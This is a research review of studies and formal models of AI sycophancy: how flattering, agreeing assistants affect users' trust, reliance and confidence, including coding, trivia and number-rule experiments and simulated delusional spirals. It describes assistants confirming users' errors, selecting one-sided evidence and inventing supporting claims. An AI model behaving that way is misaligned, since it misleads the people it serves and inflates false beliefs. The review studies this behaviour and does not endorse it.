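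Excitement also may not belong on a sycophancy scale. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues rated excitement about talking to the user just below zero, on the non-sycophantic side. Without excitement, the scale offers little evidence that people like any part of sycophancy, except that they see agreement as empathetic.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models rate all 838 conversations from which they had drawn their examples. The models' ratings separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people's did, with d between 4.5 and 5.1. The models also gave the two kinds very different ratings for excitement (d above 3.5), whereas people's ratings differed only modestly. The models may have been scoring a general impression rather than three separate qualities, so they might mislead a developer who used them to measure each part of the scale.

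### Noticing it in your own conversation

The people who filled in the scale were reading someone else's conversation. Flattery aimed at a stranger is probably easier to spot, because the reader doesn't already agree with the stranger. Someone who is sure of being right may see a chatbot's agreement as good sense.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), people worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The vast majority couldn't tell the chatbots' response styles apart. One participant said they had been too absorbed in the task to notice. Both chatbots had a pleasant tone, so there was no sudden increase in praise to alert users.

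The difference between readers and users may also explain why uncritical agreement had no relationship with trust on the scale, even though people in the conflict and political experiments clearly preferred assistants that took their side. A reader gains nothing when a chatbot tells someone else they are right. Researchers could easily check this explanation by having people talk to a chatbot and strangers rate the same transcripts.

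If people often fail to notice flattery, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. They could be told that the source is a machine, that this machine tends to flatter, or that the compliment they just received is unearned. Researchers have mostly tested the first two.

### Knowing that it is a machine

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test described here of an AI label on persuasive writing, though it did not involve flattery. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message from GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

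The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.0). People rated the message about equally accurate, and were about equally willing to share it, whichever label they saw. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

The message had about 1 point less effect when it was labelled as coming from AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human expert, and 1.8 points less when Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who hadn't believed the label. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Older people did respond less to messages labelled as AI than to those labelled as human.

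Earlier studies had found different effects of AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, an AI label made people think the source was less competent but did not change their intention to use its advice. These results are compatible if people rate a machine lower but still accept its reasons. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern when they labelled replies about personal conflicts as human or AI.

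Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, and their messages neither praised readers nor agreed with them. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about flattery. But the plain AI banner that Ibrahim and colleagues put above a sycophantic chatbot also had no detectable effect. They point out that recent legislative proposals on chatbots for social use have focused on this kind of disclosure.

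People who open an AI assistant already know that it is a machine, so a banner that repeats this may add nothing.

### Knowing that it tends to flatter

When Ibrahim and colleagues tested more direct warnings, they told people that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The conflict experiments showed that these warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more clearly than they changed their opinion of themselves.

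In the earlier live chat by Cheng and colleagues, users felt more right after talking to the agreeing assistant than to the disapproving one, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The warnings lowered that feeling by 0.08 or 0.09, about a seventh of that difference, or a third on the most favourable reading of the data. The comparison is rough because some of the 0.6 came from the effect of disapproval, which a warning about flattery could hardly remove.

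Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. A warning may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot without affecting how understood they feel, which would match Chan and Sengupta's finding about gut reactions to an advertisement. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. A warning might even make people overconfident by leading them to think they understand how the system works. The experiment doesn't test these explanations, though people did feel just as understood with a warning as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

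Other warnings have worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some first read a short paragraph warning that language models may be following prompts to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Those who read the warning changed their opinions about 48% less. Telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

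The main difference is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbots almost always argued against the user. Only people near the middle of the scale might get a chatbot that argued for the side they already leaned towards. People who hear an unwelcome argument are glad to have the warning as a reason to discount it, but to heed a warning about flattery, they have to discount something they want to believe.

This explanation is plausible, but the two results may also be closer than they look. The chatbots moved opinions only modestly, so the warning's 48% reduction amounts to about 2 to 3.5 points out of 100. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be d = 0.08 to 0.14, similar to or slightly above the non-significant effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions before and after the conversation, which makes small effects easier to detect, while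 Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards how right people felt.

The two warnings also differed in length, timing and subject. The best way to settle the question would be to give people the same warning before they talk to a chatbot that either agrees with them or opposes them.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to suggest that knowing about sycophancy should help somewhat. Simulated users who suspected that a chatbot was sycophantic became convinced of false beliefs less often than unsuspecting ones, but some still did. The suspicious users quickly grew sceptical of an extremely sycophantic chatbot but found moderate sycophancy harder to detect. Similarly, Sun and Wang's users seem to have been less suspicious of agreement without praise.

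### Teaching people to ask better questions

Training could also protect people by changing what they type and therefore what the assistant replies. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and gave a final answer. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

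Everyone watched a video that introduced sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to watch for unearned agreement, leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence.

The specialised training did not improve people's final rankings any more than the general tips did, and it did not reduce how often the assistant repeated users' wrong choices. It did lower the odds that the assistant would put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had, to about a quarter of the odds in the comparison group. But the group with the specialised training had started out with more of this mirroring, so some of the drop may just be a return to normal.

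With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Both groups had seen the first video, so the study also can't show whether learning about sycophancy helps compared with learning nothing. Koyuturk and colleagues add that the assistant may have repeated users' choices simply because those choices were already in the conversation, in which case asking it to be critical would address only part of the problem.

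### Knowing that this praise is unearned

People can't tell from a label or a general warning whether the assistant is right this time. Any user who reads a banner saying that a chatbot "may" agree with people when they are wrong can still assume they are right. The man who thought the chatbot agreed with him because he had made good points could have read such a banner and still thought so. He might have been correct, since a sycophantic assistant also agrees with people who have good arguments.

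Fogg and Nass came closest to removing this doubt in 1997, when they told people that the computer's compliments had no connection with their work. None of the recent experiments described here did the same with a language model. Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether warnings about flattery have so little effect because people enjoy praise they know is empty or because they never believe the praise they receive is empty.

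To check whether an assistant would agree with either side of a quarrel, users could borrow ELEPHANT's paired test and retell the quarrel from the other person's side. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users on Reddit already run a simpler version, asking the same question in different tones to see whether the answer changes.

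## Experiments on tasks with a checkable answer

When an assistant agrees with a mistake in someone's program or tax calculation, the user may eventually discover the resulting failure. A quarrel or a debate about immigration may have no right answer, and asking the assistant the same question twice can show that it is inconsistent but not which of its answers is right. If people trust agreeable assistants mainly because they never see them fail, trust should fall on tasks with checkable answers.

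### Trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust an assistant, for example when they rate its reliability. Reliance is whether they act on its advice. Someone might call a chatbot untrustworthy and still use its code because they have no better idea. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting an assistant's output without thinking critically about it, from under-reliance, which is dismissing advice that would have helped.

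*The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures reliance in three ways: how much people's accuracy depends on whether the chatbot is right, how often they choose its answer, right or wrong, and whether they check facts for themselves.

Reliance is especially hard to measure when the assistant agrees with people. Suppose a quiz player guesses that Napoleon died in July, the assistant confirms it, and the player answers "July". The player could have given the same answer by trusting the assistant or by ignoring it. Researchers can tell the difference more easily if the assistant contributes something of its own, such as a piece of code, or if they also test people who have no assistant.

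### Novices with a program to fix

The experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* used a task of the first kind. Bo and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student worked on two short programs, one predicting who had a high income and the other predicting wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program than for the other.

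Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions worked out what the student had misunderstood and passed this on to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and tended to correct the misunderstanding, while the other was told to be sycophantic. The researchers first tried both on 80 questions that contained a misconception. An AI judge found the sycophantic chatbot more validating on 90% of them and the other more accurate on 68%. On open-ended questions with no misconception, the two did not differ significantly.

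The researchers scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0 meant no improvement and 100 meant performing as well as a version with all four mistakes fixed. Students averaged 49 with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. The average of 5 was not statistically distinguishable from 0. Scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made the program worse.

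Before and after each session, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to +100 (certainly true). When students were initially wrong about a statement, the less sycophantic chatbot moved their confidence towards the truth, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect. But the number of statements they judged correctly did not depend significantly on which chatbot they used. The corrections seem to have changed how sure students were more than whether they judged a statement true or false. In the rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, AI use may also have strengthened people's existing beliefs.

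Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but they spent roughly 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and 3% over-relying on the other. Some of this difference comes from the definition of over-reliance, which required the chatbot to confirm a mistaken idea before the student acted on it. The less sycophantic chatbot rarely confirmed one. The equal overall reliance is more informative, because it means that students did not rely less on the chatbot that gave worse advice.

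One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a mistaken idea and received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it. The student spent several messages trying and failing to run the code, and later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more sycophantic. Yet they could see the poorer results, because the program could display its own performance scores, and they reported less improvement after working with the sycophantic chatbot. Several blamed their own prompts rather than the chatbot, including one who thought they had done worse because they had asked uninformed questions. This is an easy conclusion to draw when an assistant agrees with a mistake, because the user made the mistake first.

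An accurate chatbot could also lose trust. When another student insisted that a program was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere), the less sycophantic chatbot correctly disagreed. The student ignored its suggested fix and later rated it low on reliability, still convinced that the chatbot had been wrong.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show:

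- With 24 students, it could have missed a moderate difference in ratings.
- The researchers did not tell students which performance score to improve, so the scores gave them only ambiguous feedback.
- The less sycophantic chatbot had indirect help from the solutions, which an ordinary assistant would not have.
- No group worked without a chatbot, so the sycophantic one may have done harm or merely failed to help.

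The researchers also encouraged students to write down their theories and start from them, which made sycophancy more likely to appear. In pilot sessions, people had asked open-ended questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", and the two chatbots had behaved alike because the sycophantic one had little to agree with. The pilot sessions suggest that asking a chatbot for a diagnosis before offering one's own is an easy precaution.

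Experience with chatbots may help too. Sycophancy reduced the accuracy of students' beliefs much less among those who used chatbots more, though the sample is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

### Three trivia questions

An earlier experiment, reported in *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), found that sycophancy lowered trust. It gave 100 people three factual questions, one of which asked for the month of Napoleon's death. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a customised version instructed to agree with them. Participants guessed first, then consulted the model and gave a final answer. They had to consult it on the first question, but this was optional on the other two.

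Nobody was allowed to look anything up. But after each question, Carro showed the correct answer to half of the people in each group.

Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Stated trust rose among people with the standard version and fell among those with the sycophantic one, but no questionnaire item changed by a full point on its five-point scale.

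In the sycophantic group, the fall in stated trust was statistically significant only among people who saw the correct answers. This does not establish that trust fell because the errors became visible, since each half of the group had only about 25 people and a significant result in only one half does not show that the halves differed.

People's behavior gives little sign of a difference between those who saw the answers and those who didn't. The sycophantic model was followed throughout by 16 of the about 25 people who never saw the answers and 13 of the about 25 who did, a gap that could easily be chance. Among the about 25 standard ChatGPT users who never saw the answers, at least 22 must have followed it throughout, since only three people in the whole standard group did not. So people probably relied less on the sycophantic version even when nobody had told them it was wrong.

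Their comments support this. Of the 16 who followed the sycophantic model without ever seeing the answers, 15 said it was neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. They may have counted as following it only because it repeated their own guesses and they stuck to them. If so, the figure of 29 out of 50 overstates how many people relied on it.

Carro acknowledges that the customised model's agreement was highly exaggerated, which makes it hard to tell whether people objected to its tone or to its answers. Another problem is that Carro rejected 70 of 170 participants, some because the customised model had mistakenly prioritised accuracy over agreement. The people who remained in that group had therefore seen the most consistent, and perhaps the most obvious, sycophancy.

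Many of them also treated the model as unusual, and their loss of trust in it didn't extend to AI assistants in general. When asked whether they would keep using language models, 38% said they would under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or with a prompt that didn't ask the model to consider their beliefs.

### Showing people the answers

Experiments that did not involve sycophancy provide a much stronger test of visible error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, it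 was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The fifth conversation tested how far people still went along with it.

The questions were hard enough that people could not rely on their own knowledge to catch an error. When the researchers tried them out on 90 students, average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment was the same except that nobody saw the answers, and the third directly compared feedback with no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded people.

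| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the apparent advantage of the assistant with the worse record was not significant, so people failed to tell the two assistants apart. With feedback, people could tell them apart well, but an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded about one person in five.

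Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to rely heavily on a good assistant from the start, rather than slowly building up trust, and to pull back only when they saw evidence of errors. If people treat sycophantic assistants the same way, they will trust an assistant that agrees with their mistakes until something goes visibly wrong.

Unlike sycophantic assistants, these argued for a fixed answer whatever the user believed. Users may forgive an assistant more readily for confirming a wrong answer than for talking them out of a correct one, as some of the students with the faulty programs seem to have done.

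Of the strategies that advisers used in the conversations, flattery was the one most closely associated with success. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so advisers may have complimented people who were already starting to agree with them.

### Agreeable advice can still help

A sycophantic assistant can improve people's answers if it also tells them something useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes the largest experiment of this kind, in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer, and participants earned a bonus for getting it right. In one, for example, they had to estimate a taxpayer's bill to within $500. The others depended on preferences, such as how much of a $3 endowment to give to a stranger.

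Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for about three minutes with a baseline assistant or a more sycophantic one, or made their decision without a chat. The baseline assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. For the more sycophantic assistant, the difference was 59 points.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, chatting with the baseline assistant shrank the gap between people who had started out leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. The researchers asked 249 experts to predict this result, and 82% expected the assistant to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. On the tasks with correct answers, the same assistant made people slightly more accurate.

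Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened this pull towards the middle, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that this is because the baseline assistant, despite its bias, gave people enough information and counterarguments to outweigh the flattery.

This helps explain the much worse result with the faulty programs, where the sycophantic chatbot's instructions led it to leave out the correction the student needed. Sycophancy may do little harm when a task needs no such correction. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, for example, the complaint emails were about equally good whichever assistant had given feedback.

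An assistant can also repeat a person's mistake because it lacks the knowledge to correct it. In the survival-ranking experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues, people's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that were not among the experts' top choices. For each additional wrong item in a person's ranking, the assistant's list contained about 0.26 more wrong items. People's final accuracy was also lower when the assistant repeated more of their errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.09 lower when the assistant repeated all of a person's wrong items than when it repeated none.

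The researchers had not given GPT-4o the expert rankings, and they did not vary how often it repeated errors. It may have repeated some errors only because it was prone to the same mistakes as people. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence of harm from sycophancy than the one with the faulty programs, where the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved.

*Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also studied decisions made with AI advice. Naveed and Fain cite it among the evidence that more agreement doesn't always bring more trust or better outcomes, since the effects depend on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement.

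### Is it the visible error that costs trust?

One explanation for the mixed results on trust is that agreement lowers people's trust in an assistant only when they discover its errors. The next table shows what people could find out in each experiment with a sycophantic assistant, how they rated the assistant and how much they relied on it.

| Experiment | Could people see the errors? | Opinion of the sycophantic assistant | Reliance on it |
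|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, answers shown | Yes, after each question | Trust fell | 13 of about 25 followed it throughout |
| Carro, answers withheld | No | No significant change in trust | 16 of about 25 followed it throughout |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Partly, from the program's scores | As helpful and reliable as the other chatbot | About the same as on the other chatbot |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | No | Less useful and enjoyable than the baseline | Decisions stayed closer to people's first leanings than with the baseline |

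The ratings from the trivia experiment fit the explanation, but the other results don't. The students could see that their programs had barely improved, but still thought the sycophantic chatbot was as reliable as the other one. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people rated the more sycophantic assistant lower right after each decision, although they got no feedback on whether they had decided well.

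So people can lose trust in an assistant without seeing an error, and can still trust it after a poor result. Two further conditions would explain most of this. One is whether people blame the assistant. A trivia player who sees the right answer knows at once that the model confirmed a false one, while a student whose program still performs badly could blame many other things, including their own questions. The other is how obvious the agreement is. People who noticed that the customised ChatGPT would agree with anything had a reason to doubt it before they saw any answers. This also fits Yu and Rau's finding that trust rose and then fell as replies became more validating.

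The explanation fits the findings on reliance better than those on stated trust. Jones and colleagues found that people stopped following a bad adviser only when they got prompt and unambiguous feedback. The students got only ambiguous scores and kept following their adviser. Everyday tasks often provide even less feedback. Someone who asks an assistant about a risky investment may wait years for the result, and by then it will be hard to say how much the advice contributed.

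The trivia experiment is the only one here that both made the assistant sycophantic and varied whether people saw the correct answers, but it had only about 25 people in each half of the sycophantic group. A larger version could use subtler agreement and let people look things up, which would also show whether an agreeable assistant makes them less likely to check. LaMontagne reports that MIT researchers have begun a related experiment that separately varies how far an assistant shifts its answer towards the user's belief and how much it flatters and reassures the user, then measures the quality of users' decisions.

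## A model of how agreement raises confidence

In the political experiments, people grew surer of their opinions after talking to an assistant that took their side. Vanity or carelessness could explain this, but even someone who reasons perfectly would grow surer if she misunderstood why the assistant was agreeing with her.

### Five replies to one hunch

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The new odds that the belief is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way multiplies the odds by one and leaves the belief unchanged.

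Suppose a user has a hunch that the new lights at work are giving her headaches. She thinks it is as likely to be right as wrong, so her odds are 1 to 1. She asks an AI assistant, which looks into it. An honest assistant has a 2/3 chance of confirming the hunch if it is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. Each confirming reply is twice as likely if she is right, so it doubles her odds. After five confirming replies, her odds are 32 to 1, and she should be about 97% sure.

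Now suppose she knows the assistant confirms whatever she suggests. It would have given the same five replies if the lights were harmless, so her belief should stay at 50%.

She might also think the two kinds of assistant are equally likely. The chance of five confirmations is then ½ + ½ × (2/3)⁵, or about 0.566, if the hunch is true, and ½ + ½ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.502, if it is false. Because these chances are so close, her belief in the hunch should end up at only 53%.

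| What the user assumes | After 1 confirmation | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is honest | 67% | 80% | 97% |
| It always confirms | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Either is equally likely | 56% | 57% | 53% |

In the last row, belief rises slightly and then falls back, because a long run of agreement mostly indicates that the assistant agrees with everything. After five confirmations, she should be about 94% sure that it does.

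The 97% also depends on each reply using separate evidence. If an honest assistant described the same article in five different ways, the user would have only one piece of evidence, and her confidence should stop at 67%.

The man in Sun and Wang's experiment who thought the chatbot agreed with him because of his "good points" was using the reasoning in the first row. That reasoning would have been sound if the chatbot had been honest.

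### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

An assistant can mislead people without telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths model sycophancy as a way of choosing examples. An honest assistant draws examples from the world as it is, regardless of the user's guess, while a sycophantic one gives her examples she would expect to see if her guess were right. If she takes them for a fair sample, her reasoning is circular, because she treats examples chosen to fit her guess as evidence for it.

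A Bayesian user who sees enough examples from an honest assistant will settle on the true explanation, provided it is one of those she is considering. Batista and Griffiths show that when the assistant is sycophantic, the average belief across many users does not change, but each user is likely to grow more certain.

For example, suppose 100 people have the same headaches, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is the lights, a 30% chance that it is their screens and a 10% chance that it is coffee. If they voice guesses in those proportions, about 60 will suggest the lights, 30 the screens and 10 the coffee. After seeing enough examples chosen to fit their guess, each person will be almost certain of it. The average belief in each explanation hasn't changed, so as a group they have learned nothing. But if there is only one cause, at least 40 of them are now almost certain of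 something false.

This argument does not require people to favour their own ideas. They only have to be wrong about where the examples come from.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fitted. The rule was just that the numbers increased, but people tended to think of something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. They then tested sets like 8-10-12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule, so they never found out they were wrong.

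According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, although 21 found it eventually. People who more often proposed sets that went against their guess tended to find it sooner. Testing sets that fit a guess can also expose an error if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, because some of those sets will fail.

In the new version, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 chose the numbers, and the rule was that all three had to be even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, typed in a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The assistant then showed them a second set and later a third, and they guessed and rated again each time. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned people to one of five assistants:

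- The confirming assistant chose sets that fitted both the person's guess and the true rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by 2" might see 8-10-12.
- The disconfirming assistant chose sets that fitted the true rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14.
- The random assistant showed even numbers from a prepared list, whatever the person had guessed.
- The default assistant ran the game with no instructions about how to choose the numbers.
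- The agreeable assistant had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about how to choose the numbers.

The set 8-10-12 strengthens the guess "goes up by 2", even though it fits "all even" equally well, because a set that could contain any even numbers would be somewhat unlikely to go up by exactly two. This reasoning is sound only if the assistant chose the numbers without regard to the guess.

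| Assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to last guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People did about as badly with the unmodified model as with the one told to confirm their guesses. Those who saw random sets found the rule almost five times as often as those who used the unmodified model. With the agreeable assistant, 11.8% found the rule, and the average change in confidence fell between the extremes in the table.

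The results on confidence are the firmest. Confidence differed by about one standard deviation between people with the confirming assistant and people with the disconfirming one, a large effect after only two new sets of numbers. People who had the confirming assistant and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident.

The results on discovery are less clear. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with the confirming assistant than with the disconfirming one, but the gap of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance. They called the default and confirming assistants statistically equivalent using a margin of 11.9 points either way. That margin is wide given how few people found the rule, and it is larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming assistants, which they treat as different.

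The gap between the random and default assistants is much harder to dismiss. More people dropped out of the random group before the final rating, perhaps because they had given up. But assuming the groups began about equal in size, roughly a quarter of the random group found the rule even if every dropout is counted as a failure.

Random sets worked better than sets chosen to prove people wrong, which is a little surprising. This may be because 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but still rises in equal steps, which suggests another wrong rule, while random even numbers would often break several patterns at once. The random sets also left people much less confident, which was mostly justified, since about 70% of that group still had the wrong answer.

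It is less clear that the default assistant was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that models may choose examples that fit the user's guess for several reasons, including a tendency to continue a pattern. A model that followed 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 would confirm the most obvious guess without being influenced by the user's guess.

Instructing the agreeable assistant to praise people doesn't seem to have made it worse than the default. This is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, rather than validation, made political attitudes more extreme.

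### Delusional spiraling

In the number game, people ended up with a rule that was too narrow, even though every example they saw was valid. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models a worse outcome, delusional spiraling, in which someone becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief through long conversations with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had recorded almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote the paper.

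They simulated a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe and starts at 50%. In the simulation, vaccines are in fact safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The assistant privately sees two facts. Each has a 60% chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe and a 40% chance of suggesting that they are dangerous.
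3. With a fixed probability, called the sycophancy rate, the assistant makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule to the reply, believing that the assistant is always honest.

The trouble comes from how the assistant's replies change what she says next, even though it isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. Suppose the sycophancy rate is 60%. The first reply then has a 46% chance of suggesting danger. If it does, her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. This makes her more likely to voice that belief, so the chance that the next reply supports it rises to 52%. By the time she is 80% sure, that chance is 64%.

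Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This requires 12 more replies supporting the falsehood than opposing it. With an honest assistant, this happens by bad luck in just under 1% of conversations, by a standard calculation. With an assistant that was always sycophantic, it happened in about half of the 10,000 simulated conversations, and even a sycophancy rate of 10% raised the figure significantly. An assistant that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic assistant did at the same rate, for every rate above zero.

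Even with constant sycophancy, about half of the users in the model became convinced of the truth, and users who started out more confident in the truth were less likely to become convinced of something false. The model therefore doesn't support the description of the spiral in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* as "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

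It is also hard to say which sycophancy rate is realistic. Chandra and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 70% from the SycEval benchmark. According to Batista and Griffiths, SycEval found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. None of these figures measures how often an assistant picks the most flattering evidence in an ordinary conversation.

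Preventing the assistant from lying makes spirals rarer but does not eliminate them. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two true facts will support her 64% of the time, and a sycophantic assistant can report that one. An honest assistant choosing at random would support her only 40% of the time. A user who already believes the falsehood would therefore hear true statements that mostly favour it.

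### Why suspicious users can still go wrong

In the headache example, moderate suspicion kept the user's belief close to 50%. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew the assistant might be sycophantic but didn't know how often. These informed users initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. They learned about the assistant and the vaccines at the same time.

Suspicion greatly reduced catastrophic spirals, keeping them below 1.5% at every sycophancy rate. They were still significantly more common than with an honest assistant when the rate was between 10% and 50%. From 60% upwards they became less common, because users quickly noticed the sycophancy.

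Sycophancy is easy to detect in the headache example because the assistant is either honest or agrees with everything. Suppose that after five confirmations, a sixth reply contradicts the hunch. An assistant that always confirms could not have sent that reply, so this one must be honest, and the user can give its earlier confirmations full weight. The user's belief in the hunch rises from 53% to 94%.

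Chandra and colleagues' informed users also considered a third kind of assistant, one that agrees most of the time, as a sensible user would. But if an assistant happens to disagree a few times early on, even an informed user may underestimate how sycophantic it is and then give too much weight to its agreement. Among informed users, an assistant restricted to true facts caused more spirals than one that could invent them, probably because true but one-sided facts are harder to recognise as sycophancy.

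Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A prosecutor then arranges a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. 60% of defendants test positive, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the test works and draws the right conclusion from it, but the prosecutor has designed it so that more cases reach the threshold for conviction.

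Bayes' rule, though, limits how often informed users can become 99% sure of the falsehood. People who are 99% sure and reason correctly from correct assumptions should be wrong about one time in a hundred. So, averaged over all the sycophancy rates they considered possible, informed users can become that sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, which is close to the figure for unsuspecting users of an honest assistant. In this model, then, knowing about sycophancy removes almost all the danger, and the finding that some remains is about a small excess. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter when so many people use these assistants, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

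When the assistant was highly sycophantic, informed users discounted most of what it said and their confidence stayed near 50%, so they still lacked the information they wanted.

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, extended the model by having the user talk to a friend afterwards. At a high sycophancy rate, about 45% of unsuspecting users became deluded, compared with almost none of the informed ones. Yet informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion to the friend as unsuspecting users did. Konigsberg's explanation is that informed users hold moderate opinions, which don't make the friend suspicious. But the friend in the model believes everyone, so this can't be the cause there. A likelier reason is that Konigsberg defines distortion as the gap between what the friend ends up believing and what the friend would have believed if the user had talked to an honest assistant.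 By this definition, a user who learned nothing and leaves her friend uninformed also passes on distortion.

### Certainty, liking and real users

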